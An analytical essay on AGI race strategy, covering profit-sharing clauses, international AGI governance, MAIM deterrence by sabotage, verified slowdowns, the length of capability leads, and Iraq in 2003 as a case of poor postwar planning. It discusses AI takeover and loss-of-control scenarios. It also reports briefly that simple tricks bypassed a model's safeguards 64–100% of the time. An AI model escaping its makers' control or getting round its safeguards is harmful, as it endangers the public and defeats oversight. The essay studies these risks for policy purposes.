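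Courts may also be too weak to enforce the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company owing a windfall would be one of the most powerful actors in the world, and that it might bribe or threaten judges. Among other safeguards, they suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. Even if the clause were enforced, it would share only money. The company would still control the AI, and any stock it gave away would carry no votes. The clause also wouldn't bind a government that seized the company or won the race itself.

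### When an AI project becomes a government

Sharing the profits might not matter much if the first AGI project ended up ruling the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. The people who build AGI must decide whose instructions it follows. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, especially where the written rules are unclear or need changing. If an intelligence explosion then gave the project a decisive strategic advantage, rules written to manage research would become the constitution of a world government.

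MacAskill and Hadshar don't claim this will happen. Competitors might soon catch up, or progress might be slow. Like Bostrom, they think the government of a private company's home country could take over the company before it got that far. They describe their recommendations as weakly held and say other considerations could outweigh them.

MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer a group of democratic governments to run the project, so that if one became authoritarian the others could resist. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because otherwise a country might gain power after AGI by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones. Larger countries would have more votes. Under one vote per country, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. They acknowledge that fixed shares could become badly out of proportion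 as populations changed.

Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible assurances that the project wouldn't violate their sovereignty. This would partly be to protect the project, since the prospect of a foreign world government would give those countries another reason to sabotage it.

The case for including only democracies rests partly on what the United States would accept. MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from replacing one ruler with a system that represents a hundred million people. Extending representation to all eight billion would add much less, measured in orders of magnitude. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. These arguments bear on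 how well the project might govern, but they do little to establish its legitimacy, since people in countries such as China would still have no vote.

The founders would also adopt temporary rules and a binding commitment to renegotiate them after a set number of years. MacAskill and Hadshar expect people to design a better world government once they have more time and advanced AI to help. Planning backwards from a chosen end state, as Convergence Analysis recommends, would require the founders to settle more at the start. But temporary rules postpone the hardest bargaining until after victory. If the project has a decisive advantage by then, its members will have little reason to give up votes to outsiders, and a member that physically controls the computers may not need the votes.

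A more detailed proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, includes a draft treaty. The proposal aims to give the project a monopoly on AGI while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but members would share control over the computing power and the model weights, the files that contain a trained AI. Transferring control in advance would work better than a promise if no member could run the AI alone, though a country could still try to seize the data centres on its own territory.

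### Intelsat: a leader that agreed to renegotiate

Forethought's model for temporary rules is Intelsat, an international organisation that built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. In the early 1960s, the United States was far enough ahead in satellite technology to build a system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), also by Hadshar and MacAskill, explains why the country chose to work with partners instead.

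The American government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. A private satellite network run by the telephone company AT&T would probably not have served those goals, and imposing an American system on the world would have spoiled the propaganda. In 1962, Congress created a company called COMSAT to work with other countries, and in August 1964 the United States signed an interim agreement with several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. America's previous attempt to share a technological lead, the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, had failed.

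COMSAT managed the system, and countries had votes in proportion to their expected use of it. The United States had 60.1% at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5% as new members joined. However, for 14 kinds of important decision, it needed a further 12.5% of the votes, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. If members couldn't agree on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

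The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted American control in return for a commitment to negotiate permanent terms later. Talks began in 1969, the members agreed a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The new agreement capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and took management away from COMSAT after a transition period. It also created a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the United States had wanted to keep out.

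The United States had a large technological lead when it promised to give up some control, and it kept that promise. But it had expected its lead to shrink, and it cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. It had already made those decisions by the time it had to give up votes. It also depended on its partners throughout, because a global network needed ground stations in other countries and radio frequencies that an international body had to reserve. Breaking the agreement could have damaged the system that the United States was trying to lead.

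An AI leader might not face these pressures. Hadshar and MacAskill note that the United States would be less willing to trade away later influence if it expected its dominance to grow. AGI would also have more important military uses than communications satellites did, which would make governments more reluctant to share it. Hadshar and MacAskill therefore suggest a small group of founders with full access to the technology and a larger group of members with less.

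America's allies are in a stronger position than they were in 1964 in one respect, because the United States depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make advanced chips and on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could ask for a share of control in exchange, but their leverage would fade if the United States built its own supply chain or already had enough chips to develop AGI. Hadshar and MacAskill leave open whether the members could enforce an agreement against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage. If they couldn't, the allies would need to secure their share of control before delivering the last chips.

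## The case that no one should, or will, win decisively

Allies who bargain for a share of control still expect somebody to win. Some writers think governments should prevent a decisive win, because trying for one could lead to war, an AI nobody controls or a dictatorship. Others doubt that anyone could stay far enough ahead for long enough to dictate terms. Both groups tend to oppose racing, but they disagree about how much power AI could give the leader. Threatening to bomb a rival's data centres, for example, makes sense only if a decisive win is possible.

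### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs that would lead a government to race also count against racing. One belief is that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. The other is that states understand this and put their own survival first. The paper doesn't defend either belief, but it argues that a government holding both should expect a race to go badly, even if it is ahead.

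If superintelligence would cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China has a strong reason to stop an American project before it finishes. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories, perhaps using only cyberweapons, might look safer to Beijing than waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

They see three ways America might avoid a Chinese attack, and think none of them works. China might not realise what is at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing and America would have no reason to race either. America might hide how close it was, but spies can watch power supplies, construction sites and researchers. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, which would mean a race so close that nobody had time for safety. China could also erase the lead by stealing the American model, and if it can't, it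 has more reason to attack.

If America builds the system anyway, its makers could lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but a machine that can defeat every army would then threaten its makers too. A decisive lead also requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop and test methods of control.

If those methods work, somebody has to give the AI its orders. That person or agency will have the same advantage over other Americans that America has over China, and Congress and the courts will depend on the goodwill of whoever holds it. Aschenbrenner wanted America to win because its institutions can correct their mistakes, so this danger could undermine his reason for wanting it to win.

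None of this proves that a government should hold back, because the alternative may be worse. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. Suppose America sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back, which it considers just as bad. America will then race despite the danger. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the 20% below 10%.

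### How much trust a truce needs

Many people who think a race is inevitable treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Winning alone is worth so little because the winner still faces the risks of war, loss of control and a coup.

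With these payoffs, if p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even inspections that are far from perfect could support an agreement.

The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If the state that trusted wrongly gets −50 instead of 0, it needs to be about 86% sure it can trust its rival. A figure like −50 fits Katzke and Futerman's assumptions better than 0 does, because in the theory of state behaviour they adopt, being at an adversary's mercy is a worst case. If a leader expects winning alone to be worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. A president who is confident in the engineers and would be giving the orders might well expect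 that.

Other game theorists have reached mixed results. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) finds that the race could be a prisoner's dilemma. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. The mathematics is simple in either case, but it is hard to find out what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe a victory would be like, and whether evidence could change their minds.

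Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspection. They draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which suggests that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and would have no customers until it was finished.

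This argument was more convincing in 2024. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI is speeding up research at a company that sells its models to the public. Inspectors at such a company would have to distinguish work on the next product from an attempt to build superintelligence, even though the same researchers and chips might be used for both. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would also become harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many small sites, or with much less computing power.

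### Deterrence by sabotage

To keep the peace, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on the threat of the attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. It calls this scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that builds superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of it, and endangers its rivals even if it keeps control, so the rivals have reason to sabotage the project either way. They could begin with covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. Since every state can foresee this, none should dare to seek a "strategic monopoly", meaning enough power to upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at its mercy.

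States could still compete for advantages short of a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call one such advantage "subnuclear dominance", which might come from a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure but not its nuclear forces. They want America to make more of its own chips and adopt AI in its armed forces, and they want all states to keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

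Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, governments would need to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues against the scheme. Neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is no obvious threshold for striking, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also block the attack, which gives each side a reason to hurry.

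A defender of MAIM can answer the objection about targets by pointing out that a saboteur only needs to delay the leading project, and corrupting one training run might do that without destroying any buildings. The lack of a threshold is harder to deal with. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, yet it reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were still very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence. A foreign intelligence service would know less than either, and its government would have to decide whether to risk war based on what the service knew.

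Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A Chinese bomb threatened America much less than a Chinese strategic monopoly would, so a future president might be less restrained. But the episode shows that a government can fear a rival's project, discuss attacking it and still let it succeed, so the case for a deterrent that depends on such an attack needs better evidence.

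### A verified slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, would replace the threat of sabotage with an agreement. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan calls for a deal among all the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by America and China. The final stage of development before superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Several companies in several countries would keep developing AI slowly. The project's Daniel Kokotajlo says they would be open about "everything but the model weights", which would let outsiders check their safety work.

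Openness would make it harder for one company to pull ahead, since its competitors would soon know its methods. It would also help anyone who broke the agreement, because they could secretly race ahead starting with nearly everything the leaders knew. They would still need a great many chips, which inspectors can track more easily than ideas. The agreement is therefore safest if computing power remains the main obstacle to building superintelligence, and much less safe if better algorithms make it possible to build one in a small, hidden data centre.

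Axios lists the political obstacles to the plan: a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and an administration that has only recently accepted the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo acknowledges that his audience probably won't listen, but replies that it is still worth recommending what would actually be good. Some AI companies have since proposed their own ways to pace development, so the audience may be more receptive than he expected.

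### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

In RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prepare for the possibility that a rival gets ahead in AI. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. The strategy doesn't require a treaty or try to restrict the pace of AI. They were inspired by developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

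Survivable weapons are the best-known example. In a 1990 joint statement, which Katzke and Futerman cite, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the incentive for a first strike by giving priority to "highly survivable systems". If a surprise attack can't destroy the other side's missiles, neither side has much reason to attempt one or to panic in a crisis. Similarly, a country confident that it would survive a Chinese AI breakthrough would have less reason to bomb Chinese data centres to prevent it.

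America could do much of this alone, without trusting anyone. The strategy might also be worthwhile if AGI took decades to arrive, since Jackson expects countries well prepared for AI accidents to gain more from the technology over time. However, it assumes a country could survive a rival's breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that can locate every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, and a country facing such an AI might not survive.

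Some defences could also alarm the other side. Hendrycks and colleagues list an effective missile shield among the weapons that could destroy deterrence. America might build one to survive a Chinese lead, and China might see it as preparation for an American attack.

### Why a lead might not matter much

If no lead could become decisive, all these schemes would be unnecessary, and a sabotage campaign would be a disastrous mistake. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) supply much of the argument for this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than technical progress will.

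Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug must still go through years of clinical trials. They ask how regulators could make trials faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers. They therefore disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and with people who want to preserve institutions as they are. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" in their sense.

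Kapoor and colleagues write about society in general, but their argument also applies to a race. Suppose an army needs three years to turn a new AI model into working weapons, trained soldiers and revised tactics. A rival three months behind will have an equally good model long before the leader's army can use its own. The leader could still win by being better at adopting AI, but its lead in building models wouldn't be the reason.

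RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts two scenarios. In one, rivals invest and imitate, so the leader's early advantage shrinks, and the main uncertainty is how fast. In the other, the advantage compounds until the leader is entrenched and rivals can no longer compete. Even Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual progress would probably spread across borders before anyone pulled away. They disagree with Kapoor and colleagues mainly about how seriously to take the possibility of a sudden jump.

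The argument from slow institutions is weakest for the uses of AI that don't have to wait for them. A military hacker, for example, doesn't need a regulator's permission as a drug company does. A government that believes its survival is at stake can suspend many of its own rules. AI research, where a self-reinforcing lead would begin, also takes place largely inside companies, on their own computers.

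Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, and they want to test claims about it to get early warning of its effects. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence only about 2026, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

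### How large the leads are now

Measured leads are short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models that anyone can download with the best proprietary models on public sale. For each open model, he found the first day a proprietary model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

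The gap for Kimi was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The numbers therefore partly reflect release schedules. They also exclude unreleased models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

The gap in cybersecurity is wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry finds that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the gap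 has since "broadly held".

Leads among the top American companies look even smaller. Mantell and Stewart report that in October Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on Epoch's general index with 169 points, and Google had 166.

Anthropic has already had a temporary monopoly on a dangerous ability. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and that simple tricks bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

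Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's maker, but Epoch tested the model and also found it dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Anthropic's lead lasted long enough to help defenders repair a lot of software, but it was too short to give anyone lasting control.

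### Why task length is not power

A few months can still be a large gap if AI is improving quickly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer with a lead of m months has a time horizon 2^(m/3.6) times as long as its rival's.

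| Lead | Example | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Best public model over Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.8 |
| 6 months | Best public model over Amazon Ergo | 3.2 |
| 12 months | The lead Branwen grants race advocates | 10 |
| 24 months | The lead Aschenbrenner wants | about 100 |

The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a 12-month lead, the ratio of the leading model's time horizon to the follower's would then be between about 8 and 13. The horizons themselves are less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects both models equally doesn't change the ratio.

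Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a smaller ratio, 1.74 for a lag of 4.4 months, because it estimates that closed models take 5.5 months to double. It estimates that open models take 3.9 months, and if they kept improving that much faster, they would eventually catch up.

A model that can do tasks ten times as long doesn't make its owner ten times as powerful. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a half-finished war plan or a treaty that works half the time may be worth nothing. Success is also easiest to measure where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A government trying to dominate a rival would depend heavily on judgment that is similarly hard to check,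 such as predicting whether the rival would back down.

Task length can also understate an advantage. Once a model can do an entire critical job, such as breaking into a power grid, a small lead may matter a great deal until defenders catch up. The number of copies a country can run matters too. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries had equally good and efficient models, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. A rival that closes a three-month gap in models can therefore still be far behind in what it can do with them.

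The speed-up METR found at Anthropic is the most serious challenge to the view that leads will fade. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't fully check METR's finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

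A faster leader doesn't necessarily get further ahead, because its followers may speed up too. If Anthropic moved at twice the old speed for a year and a rival three months behind stayed at the old speed, the gap would grow from 3 months of ordinary progress to 15. But the cyber gap narrowed between 2025 and July 2026 and has roughly held since, while Anthropic was speeding up, so followers must have been speeding up too, at least in the models they release. The evidence therefore favours Kapoor and colleagues for now, but that would change if the gap began to widen or if a company built a much stronger model and kept it to itself.

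### What each view still needs to plan

Sabotage meant to prevent a decisive winner can create one. If China disabled the leading American project, the best remaining project might be Chinese, and America would have a strong reason to strike back. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme therefore needs a rule for what the attacker does with its own AI afterwards. The attacker could, for instance, promise in advance to pause its own project and admit inspectors. Each government would also have to decide who may order an attack, and on what evidence.

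A verified slowdown needs terms for dealing with a party that cheats and is already ahead when inspectors catch it. It also needs terms for 2040, because spreading development among several companies doesn't settle who governs the superintelligences they build. The Rideout strategy prepares America for a rival's lead, but America might take the lead instead. Even if the country were resilient, a president with an unexpected two-year lead would still have to decide what to offer China.

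People who expect every lead to fade need a plan for the months before it does. Anthropic decided who would get early access to Mythos Preview's weapon-like ability, and people outside the trusted group had no say. A government could settle in advance which hospitals, utilities and foreign countries should be able to protect themselves first, and when the restrictions should end. It could also specify what evidence would show that the lead wasn't fading, such as a gap that widened over several releases, and who would have to act on it.

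## Whether victors underplan: Iraq in 2003 and the research on why

A government could settle such rules before any lead appears, but governments have often won wars without deciding what to do next. In *How Wars End*, excerpted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Gideon Rose argues that American leaders have "rarely if ever closed out military conflicts smoothly and effectively". If victors usually neglect the aftermath, the winner of an AI race may well do the same. In Iraq in 2003, the best-documented case, American officials had plans and warnings before the invasion but used very few of them.

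### Rose's claim about American wars

Rose starts from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who defined war both as an act of force and as a continuation of politics. Governments find this mixture messy, so they divide the work. Civilians decide to go to war, generals fight it, and diplomats take over at the end. Rose blames this division for much of the trouble, because the way an army fights limits the possible settlements, so leaders who wait until the end to decide what they want may no longer be able to get it.

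His evidence is a history of each major American war from the First World War to Iraq, based on documents and, for the recent wars, interviews with participants. Woodrow Wilson entered the First World War hoping for a mild peace and an international organisation to protect it. Once American troops had made Germany's defeat certain, the Allies no longer needed him and imposed the terms they wanted. By the end of 1951, the main question left in the Korean War was whether captured communist soldiers had to go home against their will. The fighting continued for almost a year and a half, and the UN side suffered more than 124,000 casualties while that was the only point in dispute.

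Rose discusses the 1991 Gulf War in *How Wars End* (2011), a Carnegie Council talk about his book. President George H. W. Bush had promised to bring security and stability to the Persian Gulf, but his administration never worked out what that meant beyond expelling Iraq from Kuwait. When General Colin Powell said he expected to finish the next day, Bush asked why they shouldn't stop that night. His chief of staff noticed that this would make the ground war exactly 100 hours long. Several deputies told Rose they had thought the decision to stop was premature. The administration expected the Iraqi army to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Instead, he crushed uprisings by Shia and Kurdish Iraqis, and the United States drifted into a decade of containing Iraq, which it had wanted to avoid.

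These are different kinds of failure. Wilson had a plan but no leverage after the victory, much like a country that delivers its last computer chips to an AI leader before securing a share of control. President Truman knew what he wanted for the Korean War's prisoners and kept fighting to get it. Only in the two wars with Iraq did leaders clearly win without a workable plan for what came next. Rose's history is therefore better evidence that America ends wars badly than that it fails to plan for the aftermath.

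### The warnings about Iraq

General Anthony Zinni ran Central Command, the US military headquarters responsible for the Middle East. After American air strikes on Iraq in 1998, he realised that the United States had a plan to defeat Saddam's army but none to rebuild the country. In 1999 he held a war game, Desert Crossing, to explore what would follow Saddam's fall. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) summarises the declassified results. Participants thought that rival groups might fight for power and that the country could split along religious and ethnic lines. They also warned that restoring order might not be enough if the new government seemed weak or subservient to foreigners.

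Zinni asked the State Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to plan parts of the reconstruction, but recalls that they were "not interested". When war looked likely a few years later, Zinni, by then retired, urged Central Command to revisit Desert Crossing and found that nobody there had heard of it. General Victor Renuart says instead that planners considered the game's conclusions but rejected them because they required too many armoured divisions. Zinni's plan called for 400,000 troops, 240,000 more than Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved for the invasion.

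Other people raised similar concerns closer to the war. RAND's *After Saddam*, a study for the US Army whose research ended in September 2004, describes postwar studies by several parts of the government. The State Department ran a large project on Iraq's future, which the Defense Department mostly ignored. In February 2003, the Army War College published a list of 135 reconstruction tasks, with the organisation responsible for each. Rathmell (2005), in *Planning post-conflict reconstruction in Iraq*, rejects the common claim that the coalition had no postwar plans and thinks critics should ask whether the plans were any good.

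According to *After Saddam*, the main problem was that senior officials relied on one optimistic forecast and never seriously tested it.

| What officials assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The fighting would end decisively and leave Iraq stable | An insurgency began almost immediately |
| Iraqi police and soldiers would keep order | Most of them left their posts |
| Ministries would keep working under new leaders | Ministries could not run the country without the old ones |
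| Infrastructure would survive the war and need few repairs | It mostly survived the war, but looters wrecked much of it, and years of sanctions had already left it in poor condition |
| Many Iraqis would need emergency food and shelter | Few did |

Officials hoped to reduce American forces to between 30,000 and 40,000 by the autumn of 2003. *Mastering the Endgame of War* (Tierney, 2014) gives the target as about 30,000 by September, four months after major combat ended. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, had told the Senate in February that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz said it was "hard to conceive" that stabilising Iraq would take more troops than conquering it.

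The government created its reconstruction office on January 20, 2003, eight weeks before the invasion and more than a year after Central Command had begun planning the war. The office's head, retired general Jay Garner, later said he hadn't had enough time to plan. His staff intended to begin work in the southern city of Basra as soon as troops had secured it. In the second week of March, Garner learned that most of the troops would go straight to Baghdad instead. A rehearsal in February had also failed to settle who would keep order. Nine days before the war, Garner gave President George W. Bush and senior officials his only high-level briefing on the aftermath, and according to Tierney, they asked no questions.

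### The plan dropped in May 2003

In early March, officials finally agreed on a political plan under which an Iraqi Interim Authority would take some power immediately and more over time. RAND's *Occupying Iraq*, a history of the occupation government, finds that the agreement hid an unresolved dispute over whether the new body would really govern or just be a means for the United States to govern through Iraqis. Garner gave Iraqi leaders the impression that the occupation would be short. On April 28, a conference in Baghdad resolved to create the Interim Authority, but it "never materialized", according to *Timeline 3. Iraq*, from *War and Decision* (2008) by Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's former policy chief.

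On May 6, Bush had lunch with L. Paul Bremer, his choice to replace Garner. According to *US Blunders in Iraq* (Pfiffner 2010), Bush had intended to send a second envoy, Zalmay Khalilzad, to help assemble an Iraqi government. Bremer objected that two envoys would cause confusion about who was in charge. Bush agreed to send only Bremer, without consulting his national security adviser or Powell, by then secretary of state, who said he was "stunned". Bremer abandoned the Interim Authority and governed by decree until June 2004.

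Bremer reached Baghdad on May 12. Within two weeks, he had barred senior members of Saddam's Baath party from government jobs and dissolved the army. The National Security Council had agreed in March that the army should help keep order, and by mid-May 137,000 people had registered to return to their posts.

Historians disagree about how reckless this was. Pfiffner thinks Bremer reversed settled policy without proper debate. *Occupying Iraq* points out that officials in Washington had drafted both orders before Bremer left, that Rumsfeld had approved them, and that the army had already deserted. It also describes a longer occupation as a reasonable response to the chaos. But it faults the administration for never clearly choosing between a short occupation and a long one, never having the president's main advisers debate the choice, and not providing the resources for a long one. The new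 policy left Iraqi leaders feeling deceived.

American troops had no orders to stop the looting that followed the invasion. *After Saddam* argues that the insurgency would have had less opportunity to grow if the troops had imposed order at once, but acknowledges that nobody can prove it.

### Why officials neglected the aftermath

Overconfidence is one possible cause. Most people overrate their abilities, and Tierney cites a survey in which 70% of a million high-school students considered themselves above-average leaders. Military exercises can make this worse. In Millennium Challenge, a $250 million war game in 2002, a retired general playing the enemy sank 16 American warships with missiles and explosive-laden speedboats. The organisers restored the fleet and changed the rules so that the American side would win. But overconfidence alone doesn't explain why officials who expected an easy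 occupation were much more cautious about the fighting.

Construal level theory might explain the difference. According to this psychological theory, people judge near-term tasks mainly by whether they are feasible, and distant ones by whether the goal is desirable. Rapport (2012), in *The Long and Short of It*, applies the theory to Iraq and finds that most senior policymakers, especially Bush and Rumsfeld, were optimistic about the later stages of the war but not about combat. He argues that limited resources and friction between soldiers and civilians can't account for this pattern.

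A US inspector general quoted by Tierney found that the government had planned for the worst humanitarian outcome and the best reconstruction outcome. This fits the theory, because officials expected a refugee crisis to begin during the fighting, which would have made it seem close. But relief agencies also had long experience planning for refugees, which could have produced the same result without any psychological bias.

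People may also become less critical after making a decision. Psychologists distinguish a deliberative mindset, in which people compare options fairly carefully, from an implemental one, in which they have chosen an option and want to carry it out. Tierney suggests that American planning followed this pattern. The 1999 war game, held when an invasion was only a possibility, reflected caution, whereas the 2002 games reflected overconfidence and planners were cutting the size of the invasion force. The comparison gives his view some support, but different people were in charge by 2002. According to a history cited by Strother, the new head of Central Command, General Tommy Franks, at first still wanted 385,000 troops, and Rumsfeld insisted on far fewer, which looks more like one man's preference than a general change of mindset.

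Politics could have had a similar effect. Supporters of the invasion had argued that rebuilding Iraq would be manageable, and opponents had argued the opposite. *After Saddam* suggests that once Bush had decided to invade, officials may have mistaken warnings about the aftermath for attempts to obstruct the war.

Tierney's most distinctive explanation is an American aversion to nation-building, or using soldiers to stabilise and rebuild another country. After Vietnam, the army decided never to fight guerrillas again and destroyed its notes on how to. Bush campaigned against nation-building in 2000, and Rumsfeld thought it made foreign countries dependent. Polls show that Americans often disapprove of such missions even when they succeed, as in Bosnia and Kosovo.

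Tierney argues that this aversion was harmful in combination with overconfidence. Officials who were only overconfident might have attempted a huge reconstruction and expected it to work, while those who only disliked nation-building might have refused to invade. Officials with both traits could believe they would remove Saddam, get a democracy and bring most of the troops home within months. This is plausible, though one war can't show that both traits were necessary.

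The division between those who fight and those who govern has the most direct evidence, because participants described it themselves. Franks said he would deal with the war and told Wolfowitz to "pay attention to the day after." More than a month before the invasion, military planners warned that the campaign would destroy every means of control in Iraq and that the greatest danger would come just after the regime collapsed. They failed to persuade their commander and soon gave up. Rose quotes one of them, Lieutenant Colonel Steven Peterson, as saying that "only a fool would propose hurting the war fighting effort" to prepare for problems that might never arise.

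The government had tried to close this gap by putting the Defense Department in charge of both the war and its aftermath. But the department lacked civilian expertise and couldn't make other agencies lend it experienced staff. Tierney doubts that rivalry between departments explains why the government prepared so much better for the start of the war than for the end. His objection applies less to the division of labour as an explanation, because thousands of officers had the job of winning the war, while responsibility for the aftermath moved between several small groups with little power.

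### Was it rational to wait?

The neglect may also have been a sensible response to uncertainty. Wars are unpredictable and planners have limited time, so they might do better to concentrate on the opening, which they can foresee, and stay flexible about the rest. Feith offered a version of this defence in an interview reprinted in the Congressional Record (2004). He said an official who claimed to know what the future would look like "wouldn't get to your next sentence". He also ridiculed the idea that the Pentagon had planned only for everything going well.

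Tierney answers that armies are too large to improvise well, and that the American army took years to adapt to the insurgency. The government also had plenty of time to plan for Iraq, because it chose when to invade. It had much less time for Afghanistan. Hardly anyone in Washington was thinking about governing that country on September 10, 2001, and three months later the Taliban had fallen. Tierney adds that starting a war would never be rational if nobody could foresee anything about how wars end.

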